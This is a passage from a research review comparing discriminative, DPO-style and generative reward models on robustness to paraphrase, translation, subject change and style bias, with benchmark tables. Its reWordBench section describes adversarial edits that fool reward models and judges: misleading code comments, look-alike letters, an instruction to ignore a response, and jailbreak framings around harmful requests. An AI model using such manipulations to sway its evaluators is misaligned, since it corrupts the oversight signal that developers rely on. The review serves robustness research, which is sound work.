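| Original | 75.2% | 64.6% | 100% | 0% |
| Paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% | 100% | 0% |
| French | 64.5% | 61.6% | 72.2% | 11.1% |
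| Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% | 88.9% | 0% |

The discriminative models ranked the reworded responses more accurately in nearly every run. Razin and colleagues conclude that DPO-style models are less robust to changes in wording.

Paraphrasing lowered the discriminative models' accuracy by 6.5 points and the DPO-style models' by 6.7, which is practically the same. Translation lowered the discriminative models' accuracy far more than the DPO-style models', by 10.7 points against 3.0 in French and 9.0 against 3.4 in Spanish. The discriminative models were still more accurate after these changes because they started 10.6 points higher.

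A weak model has little accuracy to lose, so it may be fairer to compare the share of accuracy above 50 per cent, the level of guessing, that each type of model kept. By this measure, the DPO-style models were less robust than the discriminative models to paraphrasing but more robust to translation into French. After paraphrasing, the DPO-style models kept 54 per cent and the discriminative models 74 per cent. After translation, the DPO-style models kept 79 per cent and the discriminative models 58 per cent.

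This seems odd, because translation replaces more of the words. The reason may be that raising the probability of a training word lowers the probability of English synonyms that could take its place. A French word was already unlikely there, so its probability has little room to fall. Translation also preserves names, numbers and relative length, which could keep the ranking somewhat above chance. No experiment has tested this explanation.

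With 200 pairs in the test set, chance in which pairs were drawn can shift accuracy by about three points, and the reported variation between seeds does not include this. The gap of almost 11 points on paraphrases is too large to be explained by sampling, but the 3-point gap in French is less certain.

The paraphrases were mostly sound. The researchers accepted 39 of the 40 they read, and GPT-5 mini flagged 9 of all 400 as possibly invalid. Both checks were about meaning, and neither tested whether the better response was still better after the rewrite. If a person or GPT-4 had preferred a response for its clear prose, GPT-4.1 could have made the other response equally clear. Some of the drop may therefore have occurred because the responses became closer in quality. This would affect both designs, so it cannot easily explain the gap between them.

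### Why the results on familiar data disagree

The two studies got different results on the unaltered pairs. Razin and colleagues found the discriminative models 10.6 points ahead on UltraFeedback. Lin and colleagues, who also trained on UltraFeedback, found them about 3 points ahead when the base model was one of the two Gemma models, and no better when it was Mistral-7B.

Razin and colleagues attribute the gap they found to a mild surface shift. Held-out pairs resemble the training pairs in content but use different words, so a design that depends on particular words should do worse even on these pairs. If so, the gap should shrink as the training set grows and covers more of the vocabulary. The difference between the studies fits this prediction, because Lin and colleagues trained on roughly 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs, about 50 times as many as Razin and colleagues used.

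But the studies also used different base models, numbers of training passes and values of β, and neither varied the amount of data while holding the rest fixed. We therefore don't know how much of the 11-point gap on paraphrases would remain in a DPO-style model trained on a dataset of normal size. Repeating the paraphrase test on models trained on the same data, with 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 pairs, would answer this.

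### When the subject changes

Razin and colleagues found the opposite when the subject matter changed. They tested the chat-trained models on mathematics and code, then repeated the experiment with models trained on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a dataset of correct and incorrect mathematical solutions.

| Test pairs | Trained on chat: discriminative | Trained on chat: DPO-style | Trained on mathematics: discriminative | Trained on mathematics: DPO-style |
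|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | 75.2% | 64.6% | 48.7% | 47.5% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardBench mathematics | 51.3% | 73.7% | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% | 60.4% | 74.0% |

The chat-trained DPO-style models were 22 points more accurate on RewardBench mathematics, where they won 78 per cent of the matched runs, and 8 points more accurate on code, where they won 72 per cent. The designs tied on RewardMATH. DPO-style models trained on mathematics also did 14 points better on code.

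These advantages are as large as any that the discriminative models showed on reworded chat. On this evidence, a developer who expects a reward model's inputs to contain new subjects more often than new phrasings would have reason to prefer the DPO-style design. Razin and colleagues leave explaining the advantage to future work.

Which design does best on RewardBench mathematics depends on how the test differs from the training data. The 200 pairs are a domain shift for models trained on chat, and the DPO-style models do better. For models trained on RewardMATH, the same pairs are a surface shift, because the subject is familiar but the style of the solutions is not, and the discriminative models do better by 47 points.

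However, these pairs are a poor test of how well a model recognises correct solutions, because the chosen and rejected responses also differ in their use of the LaTeX boxes and Markdown headings that Wu and colleagues noticed. A model could score 98.8 per cent, or 51.5, because of what it learned about layout from its training data. The RewardBench pairs are also not rewordings of RewardMATH pairs, so classifying the change as a surface shift depends on the researchers' judgement that the two sets share a subject.

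Lin and colleagues report figures that conflict with the domain-shift result. On the reasoning category of RewardBench, which consists of mathematics and code, their discriminative Gemma-2B model trained on UltraFeedback scored 83.0 per cent and the DPO-style one 71.7. After training on Chatbot Arena, the DPO-style model scored higher, with 73.6 per cent against 62.0. DPO-style models therefore have an advantage on new subjects only in some settings, probably depending on the amount and kind of training data.

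The gap between a model's scores did not indicate these failures. Razin and colleagues measured the average absolute gap between the two scores in a pair and divided it by the standard deviation of the scores, so that they could compare models with different scales. For the discriminative models trained on chat, this margin was 1.01 on familiar pairs and 1.09 on RewardBench mathematics, where their rankings were little better than chance. The discriminative models had wider margins than the DPO-style models on every test set. Wide margins can speed up reinforcement learning, including learning of the wrong behaviour when the reward model ranks a pair incorrectly.

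### Whether a DPO-style model must learn to write correct answers

Before Razin and colleagues, the usual explanation for the weakness of DPO-style models was that a DPO-style score rises when the model becomes more likely to produce a response. The model might therefore have to learn to write correct answers, which is often much harder than recognising them, as a discriminative model does.

Theorem 1 in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* shows that this reasoning is mistaken. Suppose that every response to a prompt is either correct or incorrect. Take the reference model's probabilities, multiply those of all the correct responses by exp(δ/β), where δ is any positive number, and rescale the total to one. Rescaling changes every score for that prompt by the same amount, so each correct response now scores exactly δ more than each incorrect one. The new model ranks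 every pair correctly, yet its total probability of writing a correct response satisfies

$$\pi(\text{correct} \mid x) \le \pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{correct} \mid x) \cdot e^{\delta/\beta}$$

For example, if β and δ are both 0.1, the factor is e, or about 2.7. If the reference model writes a correct answer once in a million attempts, the new model does so fewer than three times in a million, even though it ranks every pair correctly. Any positive margin is enough for a correct ranking, so δ could be even smaller and the two models' probabilities almost identical.

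The theorem proves that such a model exists, but not that training will find it. Razin and colleagues therefore tested a task in which answers are easy to check but hard to find. The task involves Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route only requires confirming that each step follows an existing link. No known method finds such routes quickly in all large networks, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

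Each prompt described a network of 10 points with at least one such cycle. The chosen response listed the points in an order that formed a cycle, and the rejected response listed them in an order that did not. The researchers trained both designs from Pythia-1B, a small open language model, on 1,000 pairs. On 200 new pairs, the DPO-style model scored 0.993 and the discriminative model scored 0.980. The DPO-style model produced no correct cycles when asked to write one for each network in the training and test sets.

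This is good evidence that a DPO-style model can learn to recognise responses that it cannot write. However, the task is artificial, and its short responses all use the same few tokens, so dependence on particular words should do the least harm here. Having to assign probabilities to whole responses could still make training less efficient on ordinary text.

Razin and colleagues also tested whether the gap arises because a DPO-style score uses all of the response's hidden states, not just the last one. They trained a discriminative version of Llama 3.1 8B whose head took the average of these states as input. It behaved like the ordinary discriminative model, so using intermediate states does not seem to cause the gap.

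### Generative models trained on the same pairs

Comparisons that include generative models are harder to control, because the design also changes the input and usually the loss.

Razin and colleagues included the simplest kind of generative reward model, a verifier that answers "Yes" or "No" without written reasoning. Their analysis predicts that this design should handle new wording much as a discriminative model does, because the response is only an input and training always adjusts the probabilities of the same two tokens, "Yes" and "No".

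The results matched the prediction. The verifiers ranked all the paraphrased statements of agreement and disagreement correctly. On chat, they beat the DPO-style models in every run with paraphrased responses and did not lose to them in any run with translated responses. The next table compares the verifiers with the discriminative models trained on the same 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs.

| Test pairs | Discriminative | Generative ("Yes" probability) |
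|---|---|---|
| Original chat responses | 75.2% | 71.4% |
| Paraphrased | 68.7% | 66.7% |
| French | 64.5% | 66.0% |
| Spanish | 66.2% | 67.2% |
| Mathematics and code, average | 62.1% | 61.6% |

The generative models lost 4 to 5 points when the wording or language changed, compared with 6.5 to 10.7 for the discriminative models. However, the generative models started lower, and the two designs ended with almost the same accuracy. On the reworded sets, they differed by 1 to 2 points, which is within the sampling error. These results therefore give no reason to prefer either design for accuracy on reworded responses, though a user who needs accuracy to stay steady might choose the generative model.

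The verifiers did not show a smaller drop in score on mathematics. After training on RewardMATH, they scored 97.9 per cent on familiar pairs and 91.8 per cent on RewardBench mathematics. The discriminative models scored 98.8 per cent on RewardBench mathematics.

GRAM reports a much larger comparison. Wang and colleagues trained discriminative models and pairwise judges on the same 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a general-purpose preference dataset, using two Llama base models. They tested the models on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on two other benchmarks, RewardBench and HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The figures below are for the plain versions of each design, without the extra pre-training that GRAM adds.

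| Base model and design | Unified-Feedback (familiar) | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, discriminative | 69.3% | 74.1% | 76.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, generative | 66.8% | 80.0% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, discriminative | 68.3% | 72.8% | 76.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, generative | 65.3% | 78.8% | 77.2% |

The discriminative models scored 2.5 to 3 points higher on familiar data, but the generative ones scored about 6 points higher on RewardBench. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Bradley–Terry loss gives such a strong training signal that a capable language model overfits. A generative judge has a harder task because it must process a template and two responses in one sequence, and they think this pushes it to learn more general rules. They did not test this explanation separately.

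Some of the judge's advantage may come from seeing both responses together rather than from being generative. The judge can compare them directly, and averaging its probabilities over both orders of presentation removes some of its errors. Razin and colleagues tested generative verifiers that read one response at a time. Under a change of subject, those trained on chat scored 61.6 per cent against 62.1 for the discriminative models, but those trained on mathematics scored 56.3 against 50.5. A generative model can therefore have an advantage without seeing both responses together, though not in every setting.

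The training method also affects accuracy. When Wang and colleagues added an ordinary text-prediction loss to the 8-billion-parameter discriminative model, its accuracy on RewardBench rose from 74.1 to 77.4 per cent, closing more than half of the gap. The same change lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 72.8 to 71.2 per cent.

### Whether GRAM tested new wording or new subjects

RewardBench differs from Unified-Feedback in its prompts, answer sources and mix of topics, not just in wording, so the 6-point lead does not measure robustness to surface perturbations.

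The results by category don't show which kind of shift was responsible. With the 8-billion-parameter base model, the generative design had its largest lead, 7.9 points, on ordinary chat, a familiar subject for a model trained on general preferences. That would suggest that it handles unfamiliar phrasing or unfamiliar kinds of answer better. With the 3-billion-parameter model, its lead was only 1.3 points on ordinary chat and was largest, at 10 points, on reasoning, which looks more like better handling of new subjects.

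A direct test would paraphrase the held-out Unified-Feedback pairs and measure how much accuracy each design loses. Until someone does this, the closest evidence on the effect of wording comes from the small verifiers trained on UltraFeedback. As in GRAM, the generative models lose less accuracy when the data changes, but they don't end up well ahead as they do in GRAM.

Wang and colleagues found that the difference between discriminative and generative models persists when a reward model selects outputs. They had each model pick the best of up to 244 responses and scored its picks with two other reward models, one trained on Unified-Feedback and one on a separate dataset that better matched the test prompts. The discriminative models' picks scored well with the first and less well with the second. For the plain versions of both designs, scores from the second began to fall at roughly 54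 responses per prompt, which shows that generative models could also be over-optimised.

More accurate ranking does not guarantee a better training signal. *RRC* (August 2026) trained a discriminative and a generative reward model from Llama 3.2 3B on the same labelled pairs. The generative model was significantly better at ranking responses, but using its output as the reward in reinforcement learning brought only marginal improvements. *RRC* attributes this to a mismatch between training and use. The model is trained to pick the better of two responses, but reinforcement learning uses the probability of the verdict token to score a single response.

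## Released models tested on rewritten benchmark questions

In the experiments above, researchers trained their own reward models. Developers often choose among released models instead, and two benchmarks test how those respond to changes in wording and style. reWordBench covers discriminative and generative models, and RM-Bench covers discriminative and DPO-style ones, so neither compares all three families.

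### The 28 transformations in reWordBench

Wu and colleagues sort their 28 transformations of RewardBench pairs into three groups.

Nine are controlled transformations, which place the original text inside a fixed template. Some are mild, such as putting quotation marks around the prompt and responses, as in the ocean-animals example, or appending five meaningless phrases, each either "and true is true" or "and false is not true". Others are harsher, such as one that puts the better response in front of the prompt and tells the model to ignore it. Two more briefly explain a cipher and then give the prompt encoded in it, with every letter shifted by 13 places in one and 2 in the other.

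Ten naturalistic transformations imitate the noise in real inputs. They include paraphrases by a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, typing errors in 30 per cent of the words, and five rounds of translation into Spanish and back. Another replaces letters with characters that look the same but are encoded differently, such as the Cyrillic "е" for the Latin "e". The ten transformations apply to conversation and safety pairs but not to mathematics or code.

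The remaining nine transformations apply to one subject each. In Python pairs, one transformation shortens the variable names in both programs, and another adds the comment "# bad" to every line of the correct program and "# good" to every line of the incorrect one. In mathematics pairs, the two responses swap their answer formats. In safety pairs, four well-known jailbreaks (prompts written to make a language model drop its restrictions) surround the harmful request, and the response that refuses should still score higher.

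Wu and colleagues describe some of the transformations as "somewhat adversarial". The clearest cases are the jailbreaks, the misleading comments, and the transformation that appends the incorrect program to the correct one and vice versa. The researchers designed them all by hand without looking for any one model's weaknesses, and expect attacks tuned to a particular model to do more damage.

The naturalistic transformations are less adversarial, but they preserve meaning only approximately. In Wu and colleagues' examples, converting text to speech and back turns "Dolphin and shark" into "Dolphin in Shark", and deleting a word leaves "Name two animal species that in the ocean." Their similarity check covers back-translation, speech conversion and word deletion, but not the paraphrases.

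The ciphers keep the meaning only for a model that can decode them. In the printed example of the two-place cipher, the instructions wrongly give the shift as 13 places, but the sample message beside them uses the correct shift. If the test used that wording, the contradiction may have caused some errors.

### How the researchers chose the models and read their preferences

Wu and colleagues started with the ten highest-ranked discriminative models on the RewardBench leaderboard on 2 December 2024. Dropping older versions of the same model left seven, with 3 to 27 billion parameters. Of the ten highest-ranked generative models, only three were publicly available: Skywork-Critic in 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions, and Meta's Self-taught Evaluator, also with 70 billion parameters. The version of the paper published at the EMNLP conference in November 2025 adds the November 2024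 release of GPT-4o, a general-purpose model.

The researchers compared the two responses' scores for the discriminative models, and the probabilities of the verdict tokens "A" and "B" for the three public generative models. They asked GPT-4o which response it preferred. The three public generative models apparently gave their verdicts without written reasoning, so the results provide little evidence about judges that reason first.

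### Accuracy drops by family

The table gives the accuracy drop in percentage points for ten of the transformations. A negative number means accuracy rose. The figures for GPT-4o are rounded to whole points.

| Transformation | Seven discriminative models: median (range) | Skywork-Critic 8B | Skywork-Critic 70B | Self-taught Evaluator 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks | 0.2 (−3.6 to 2.1) | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 |
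| Better response before the prompt, to be ignored | 15.2 (2.7 to 42.8) | 12.6 | 13.8 | 5.1 | 2 |
| Prompt in 13-place cipher | 24.6 (4.7 to 64.3) | 14.3 | 9.0 | 13.9 | 9 |
| Paraphrase | 12.0 (7.9 to 15.6) | 11.3 | 9.8 | 14.9 | 7 |
| Typing errors from neighbouring keys | 6.3 (−6.0 to 16.8) | 3.3 | 2.3 | 5.8 | 3 |
| Look-alike letters | 31.7 (19.8 to 39.0) | 32.6 | 32.4 | 31.8 | 9 |
| Mathematics formats swapped | 7.6 (−0.9 to 22.6) | 14.8 | 14.8 | 5.4 | 19 |
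| Misleading code comments | 63.4 (40.2 to 86.0) | 76.2 | 56.7 | 34.8 | 30 |
| Other program appended | 49.4 (31.1 to 78.0) | 35.4 | 49.4 | 17.1 | 54 |
| Second jailbreak prompt | 12.4 (−8.4 to 55.3) | −4.5 | 3.1 | 82.4 | 2 |

Every model lost accuracy when the text was paraphrased or its letters were replaced with look-alikes. With look-alike letters, the ten public models ranked only 51 to 63 per cent of pairs correctly, although a person could not see the change. Stray quotation marks hardly affected any model's accuracy.

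Some changes pushed accuracy far below 50 per cent, meaning the model usually preferred the worse response. Misleading comments cut the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter discriminative model from 96.3 to 10.4 per cent, and that of Skywork-Critic 8B from 97.0 to 20.7. When the researchers instead added "# bad" to both programs, the discriminative models' median drop was only 2.4 points, and no generative model lost more than 4.3. The models were therefore treating the comments as evidence about the code. This is partly reasonable, since a correct program is a worse answer if its comments label every line as bad.

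Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a discriminative model, fell from over 95 to 73 per cent when the researchers swapped the mathematics formats. InternLM2-20B, also discriminative, rose from 94.0 to 94.9 per cent on the same pairs, so a discriminative design does not force a model to rely on the answer's format. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model prompted to act as a judge, fell from 79 to 59 per cent, which shows that the problem is not confined to specialised reward models.

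The ranking of the discriminative models also changed. The most accurate model on the original pairs lost first place under 18 of the 28 transformations. Each transformation applies to its own set of pairs, so the original leader differs between subjects. The count somewhat overstates the change, because a few leaders lost by less than a point. It also appears to include three Python tests in which two models tied for first on the original code and only one fell behind. Still, a developer who picked the leader on RewardBench would often not have had the most accurate model on noisier inputs.

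### Whether both families are equally brittle

Wu and colleagues conclude that discriminative and generative models suffer similar drops. Their figures support this for the ten naturalistic transformations. On average across these, the three generative models lost 8.0, 9.5 and 10.3 points, and six of the seven discriminative models lost between 6.7 and 14.7.

The difference between the two types is larger on the controlled transformations, where the generative models lost about 6 points on average and the same six discriminative models lost between 8 and 22. Much of that difference comes from the two ciphers. A model that cannot decode the prompt has to judge the responses without knowing the question, so the ciphers partly test decoding ability. Without the ciphers, the generative models lost 2.4 to 3.8 points and the six discriminative models lost 3.2 to 10.6, so the ranges overlap.

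The results for the seventh discriminative model, QRM-Llama3.1-8B, are hard to interpret. It gained accuracy under most of the controlled transformations and lost only 1.2 points on average under the naturalistic ones, but it had ranked only 71 per cent of the original pairs correctly. Appending the meaningless phrases raised its accuracy by 12.9 points. The 27-billion-parameter Skywork model also started low, at 79 per cent, compared with 87 to 92 for the other five. These scores are oddly low for models from the top ten of the leaderboard. The two models may not have run as their developers intended, because the gaps seem too large to be explained by Wu and colleagues averaging over pairs differently from RewardBench.

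The discriminative Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and the generative Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B share a developer, a size and a base model, so comparing them removes some of the other differences. They lost an average of 9.9 and 9.5 points, respectively, under the naturalistic transformations, and 4.1 and 3.1 under the controlled ones, excluding the ciphers. Their training may still have differed, but this pair gives little sign that either family handles surface changes much better.

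Reward models of the same type can respond very differently to a jailbreak. Among the generative models, the second jailbreak, which sets the request in a story about an amoral chatbot, reduced the Self-taught Evaluator's accuracy from 90.6 to 8.2 per cent but raised Skywork-Critic 8B's from 91.4 to 95.9 per cent. Among the discriminative models, InternLM2-20B fell from 87.1 to 31.8 per cent, while Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B lost less than a percentage point.

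The results show that both discriminative and generative models can be brittle, but not that they are equally brittle. Two of the three public generative models come from one developer, and two have 70 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the largest discriminative model. This difference in size could explain an apparent advantage of the generative design or hide a disadvantage.

### How RM-Bench separates correctness from style

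reWordBench mostly applies the same change to both responses. In use, a reward model often has to compare answers that differ in style, and the worse answer may look better. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, built a test of this situation, which they presented at the ICLR conference in 2025.

Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect response. GPT-4o usually wrote both, so the reward model cannot pick the right answer by recognising the output of a stronger model. For chat, the researchers had GPT-4o insert a factual error into a correct answer, and people checked both versions. For mathematics and code, they sampled several solutions and used known answers or automatic tests to find a correct and an incorrect one. The safety prompts include harmful requests that the model should refuse and harmless but alarming-sounding requests that it should answer. An uncensored Llama model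 wrote the harmful responses.

The researchers then produced a concise, a plain and a Markdown version of each response. Pairing the three correct versions with the three incorrect ones gives nine comparisons for each prompt. Style favours the correct response in the three easy comparisons and the incorrect response in the three hard ones, and the styles match in the three normal ones.

Guessing gives 50 per cent on each set of comparisons. A model that always chose the more elaborate response would score 100 per cent on the easy comparisons and zero on the hard ones, and about 50 per cent overall.

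One example concerns Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition. A discriminative model scored the correct short answer 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. Making the wrong answer longer raised its score to 4.66, above that of the correct answer.

Changing the style also changes some of the content. A summary of a mathematical solution omits steps that a reader may reasonably value. But extra explanation does not make a wrong answer right, so hard accuracy still measures a real failure.

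### How far accuracy falls when style favours the wrong answer

Liu, Yao and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models, all from 2024 or earlier. The table shows some of the best discriminative models and two chat models trained with DPO.

| Model | Family | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Discriminative | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | Discriminative | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
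| InternLM2-20B-Reward | Discriminative | 82.6% | 71.6% | 50.7% |
| Tulu 2 DPO 13B | DPO-style | 86.9% | 66.7% | 37.7% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | DPO-style | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

The Skywork model had the highest overall average, 70.1 per cent, but its accuracy fell by 28 points when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style. A high safety score raised its average on these hard comparisons. It scored 97.2 per cent on harmful requests, where a refusal and a dangerous answer are easy to tell apart, but only 33.9 on chat, 28.4 on mathematics and 30.7 on code.

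SOLAR did better on hard comparisons than on easy ones, so it tended to favour plainer answers. High accuracy on hard comparisons can therefore come from a bias against elaborate answers.

Predicting several qualities individually did not solve the problem either. Nemotron scores correctness and verbosity separately, but its correctness scores clearly separated right from wrong answers only in the safety pairs. In mathematics and code, the scores of right and wrong answers largely overlapped.

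Liu, Yao and colleagues also tested whether a reward model's benchmark accuracy correlates with the performance of the policy trained with it. They used four discriminative Tulu reward models and the policies that other researchers had trained with them. RM-Bench accuracy had a correlation of 0.55 with the policies' performance on mathematics, code and safety tasks, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. With only four reward models, neither correlation is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

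### DPO-style and discriminative models trained on the same preferences

RM-Bench compares discriminative and DPO-style models from the Tulu 2.5 series that differ in little besides their family. The models have 13 billion parameters and were trained on the same four preference datasets. Liu, Yao and colleagues computed the DPO-style scores with Tulu 2 13B as the reference model.

| Training data | Family | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
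|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Discriminative | 69.2% | 61.4% | 49.7% | 60.1% |
| HH-RLHF | DPO-style | 53.6% | 63.0% | 69.6% | 62.1% |
| StackExchange | Discriminative | 86.7% | 60.3% | 23.7% | 56.9% |
| StackExchange | DPO-style | 79.5% | 63.0% | 37.2% | 59.9% |
| Nectar | Discriminative | 61.5% | 55.5% | 45.4% | 54.1% |
| Nectar | DPO-style | 86.7% | 64.3% | 25.4% | 58.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | Discriminative | 87.0% | 54.2% | 15.5% | 52.2% |
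| Chatbot Arena | DPO-style | 82.8% | 60.2% | 29.5% | 57.5% |

The DPO-style model averaged 2 to 5 points higher on all four datasets. It also did better on the normal comparisons in each dataset, so its advantage does not depend on a difference in style.

The results on style are less consistent. For StackExchange and Chatbot Arena, the DPO-style model had the smaller gap between easy and hard accuracy. For HH-RLHF, the gaps were similar in size, but the discriminative model favoured elaborate answers and the DPO-style model favoured plain ones. For Nectar, the DPO-style model's gap was 61 points and the discriminative model's was 16.

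That gap is small because two large, opposite biases partly cancelled in the average. In chat, the discriminative Nectar model favoured elaborate answers, scoring 74.5 per cent on easy comparisons and 15.9 per cent on hard ones. In mathematics, it favoured plain answers, scoring 32.1 per cent on easy comparisons and 63.6 per cent on hard ones. The training data therefore affected both the strength and the direction of the style bias, and neither family was reliably less biased.

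Liu, Yao and colleagues attribute the DPO-style models' advantage to the reference model. When they left it out, average accuracy fell by 6 to 14 points, and all four DPO-style models did worse than their discriminative counterparts. *RewardBench* (2024) also reports clear losses without the reference model. Replacing it with a similar model reduced one DPO-style model to about the level of guessing. This is a practical problem because some developers do not say which reference model they used.

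The test without a reference model shows that DPO-style scores need one on RM-Bench, but not that the reference model explains their advantage over discriminative models. RM-Bench deliberately varies response length, so plain log-probability, which favours short responses, was bound to do badly on many comparisons.

### How this fits with the evidence on wording

RM-Bench measures a different ability from the test by Razin and colleagues, who found DPO-style models less accurate on paraphrased responses, so the two sets of results need not conflict. Razin and colleagues rewrote both responses, so the models had to recognise familiar content in new words. RM-Bench has no test in which a response is reworded but keeps its style. Its normal comparisons test whether a model notices an error, which may be a single wrong word in one of two otherwise similar answers.

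Heavy dependence on individual words could make DPO-style models both less invariant to paraphrases and more sensitive to small factual errors. In the Schrödinger example, a DPO-style score includes a separate term for "superposition" or "entanglement", while most of the other words are the same in both short answers. A discriminative model has to carry the difference through to its final hidden state.

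The results by subject partly fit this explanation. On normal chat comparisons, where the incorrect answers were correct ones with factual errors inserted, the four DPO-style models averaged 71.0 per cent and the discriminative ones 57.3. In mathematics and code, where the incorrect answer was a separately written solution, both families averaged between 51 and 53 per cent. But RM-Bench does not report results for single-word errors separately, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

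The four discriminative models were also weak, averaging 52 to 60 per cent on RM-Bench, while several others with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored about 67 or more. Different training settings might have narrowed or reversed the gap. Lin and colleagues, who tuned the settings for each family, usually found that discriminative models did better on unseen data. The Tulu results are therefore good evidence that DPO-style models can match or beat discriminative ones on subtle errors, but weak evidence that they generally do.

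### Results for newer models

The models in both benchmarks are now old, and later work only partly updates the comparison. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) applied reWordBench to newly trained reward models based on Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, but it compared training methods rather than reward model families. Wu and colleagues' remedy, training a model to give paraphrases similar scores, is also a change within one family.

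*RMGAP* (2026) includes the more recent Skywork-Reward-V2 series. The version based on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 68.0 per cent, compared with 64.7 for the older Skywork model with the same base. *RMGAP* tests how well reward models generalise across diverse preferences, including preferences about style. To score well, a model must respond to style when the user cares about it, so the 3-point gain does not show that the newer model is better at ignoring harmless changes.

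## How far training changes robustness within a family

Differences in training can make one discriminative model more robust than another, and the same is true of generative models. The clearest evidence comes from experiments that keep the design fixed and change only the training.

### Penalising different scores for paraphrases

Wu and colleagues trained a discriminative model on HelpSteer2, a dataset of open-ended conversations with five ratings for each response. The model predicts the ratings by regression, and a fixed weighted sum turns them into one score. To make the model more robust, the researchers had a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model paraphrase every response, then penalised any difference between the scores of the response y and its paraphrase ỹ. For a single rating s, the loss is

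$$L_{\text{reg}} = (r(x,y) - s)^2 + \alpha \, (r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde{y}))^2$$

They set α to 10 in the main experiments. For comparison, they also trained a model that treated the paraphrases as extra examples with the same rating:

$$L_{\text{aug}} = (r(x,y) - s)^2 + (r(x,\tilde{y}) - s)^2$$

This second loss also pulls the two scores together, since both should equal s, but only weakly. If m is the average of the two scores, the loss equals

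$$L_{\text{aug}} = 2(m - s)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde{y}))^2$$

In the augmentation loss, agreement between the scores of a response and its paraphrase has a quarter of the weight of accuracy, while in the regularised loss it has ten times the weight. Suppose the rating is 4, the response scores 3.5 and its paraphrase scores 3.0. Moving both scores to 3.25 lowers the augmentation loss only from 1.25 to 1.13, but it lowers the regularised loss from 2.75 to 0.56.

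The table shows ranking accuracy on the original RewardBench pairs, then on the transformed pairs in reWordBench, with the accuracy drop in brackets.

| Category | Standard training | Paraphrases as extra data | Regularised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% (15.3) | 93.0% → 80.8% (12.2) | 90.5% → 82.6% (7.9) |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 54.1% (16.6) | 67.5% → 54.6% (12.9) | 66.4% → 57.7% (8.7) |
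| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% (9.2) | 79.8% → 72.6% (7.2) | 78.9% → 73.1% (5.8) |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% (20.7) | 85.2% → 67.0% (18.2) | 84.9% → 69.1% (15.8) |

The regularised model had the smallest drop in accuracy from original to transformed pairs in every category, and its drop in the two chat categories was roughly half the standard model's. But part of this improvement came from lower accuracy on the original pairs. In Chat, the drop shrank by 7.4 points, of which 4.3 came from higher accuracy on transformed pairs and 3.1 from lower accuracy on original ones. In Chat Hard, where the pairs differ more subtly, lower accuracy on original pairs accounted for more than half of the reduction.

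In Safety, the regularised model was less accurate than the standard model on both the original and the transformed pairs, although its accuracy dropped less between them. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because HelpSteer2 lacks explicit safety examples. However, the dataset also lacks explicit code and arithmetic examples, and regularisation still raised accuracy on transformed Reasoning pairs by 3.2 points.

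The benefit extended well beyond paraphrases. In Chat Hard, the drop under paraphrasing barely changed, from 6.6 to 6.4 points, while the average drop under the other transformations fell from 17.1 to 8.9. The penalty may therefore make the score less sensitive to small changes of any kind, not just teach the model which phrases are equivalent. That would also explain the lower accuracy on original pairs that differ subtly. Testing this would require pairs in which a small edit changes the meaning.

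The researchers also tried paraphrasing the prompts, but this worked less well in preliminary experiments. Results from robotics are more encouraging. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) studies vision-language reward models, which score a robot's movements against a written instruction. Averaging over several paraphrases of the instruction made the scores more stable, but required several queries per score and left some contradictions. Training the model to give consistent scores across paraphrases improved robustness and accuracy without extra queries.

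### Whether the more robust model selected better outputs

Wu and colleagues also used the standard and regularised reward models to choose the best of 64 responses to each prompt. In a second test, they fine-tuned a language model on each reward model's choices. Llama 3 70B then compared the outputs, and those obtained with the regularised model won up to 59 per cent of the time.

The same language model that wrote the training paraphrases also judged the outputs, and no people did. To check for a bias towards length, the researchers repeated the comparison on outputs that differed in length by at most three tokens. The regularised model won 58 and 57 per cent of the best-of-64 comparisons on two sets of prompts, and 52 per cent after fine-tuning. Each figure comes from 100 to 250 comparisons, so its standard error is about 3 to 5 percentage points. The result after fine-tuning could easily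 be chance, and the best-of-64 results are modest evidence of an improvement.

### Training for sensitivity as well as invariance

The paraphrase penalty encourages invariance but does not directly keep the model sensitive to real differences in quality. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* presents CROME, a method that trains for both.

CROME starts with about 60,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, identifies five attributes that affect an answer's quality, such as factual accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites answers to make one attribute better or worse while changing as little else as possible. Each rewrite and its original form a new preference pair, and the reward model learns from these pairs which changes should affect its ranking.

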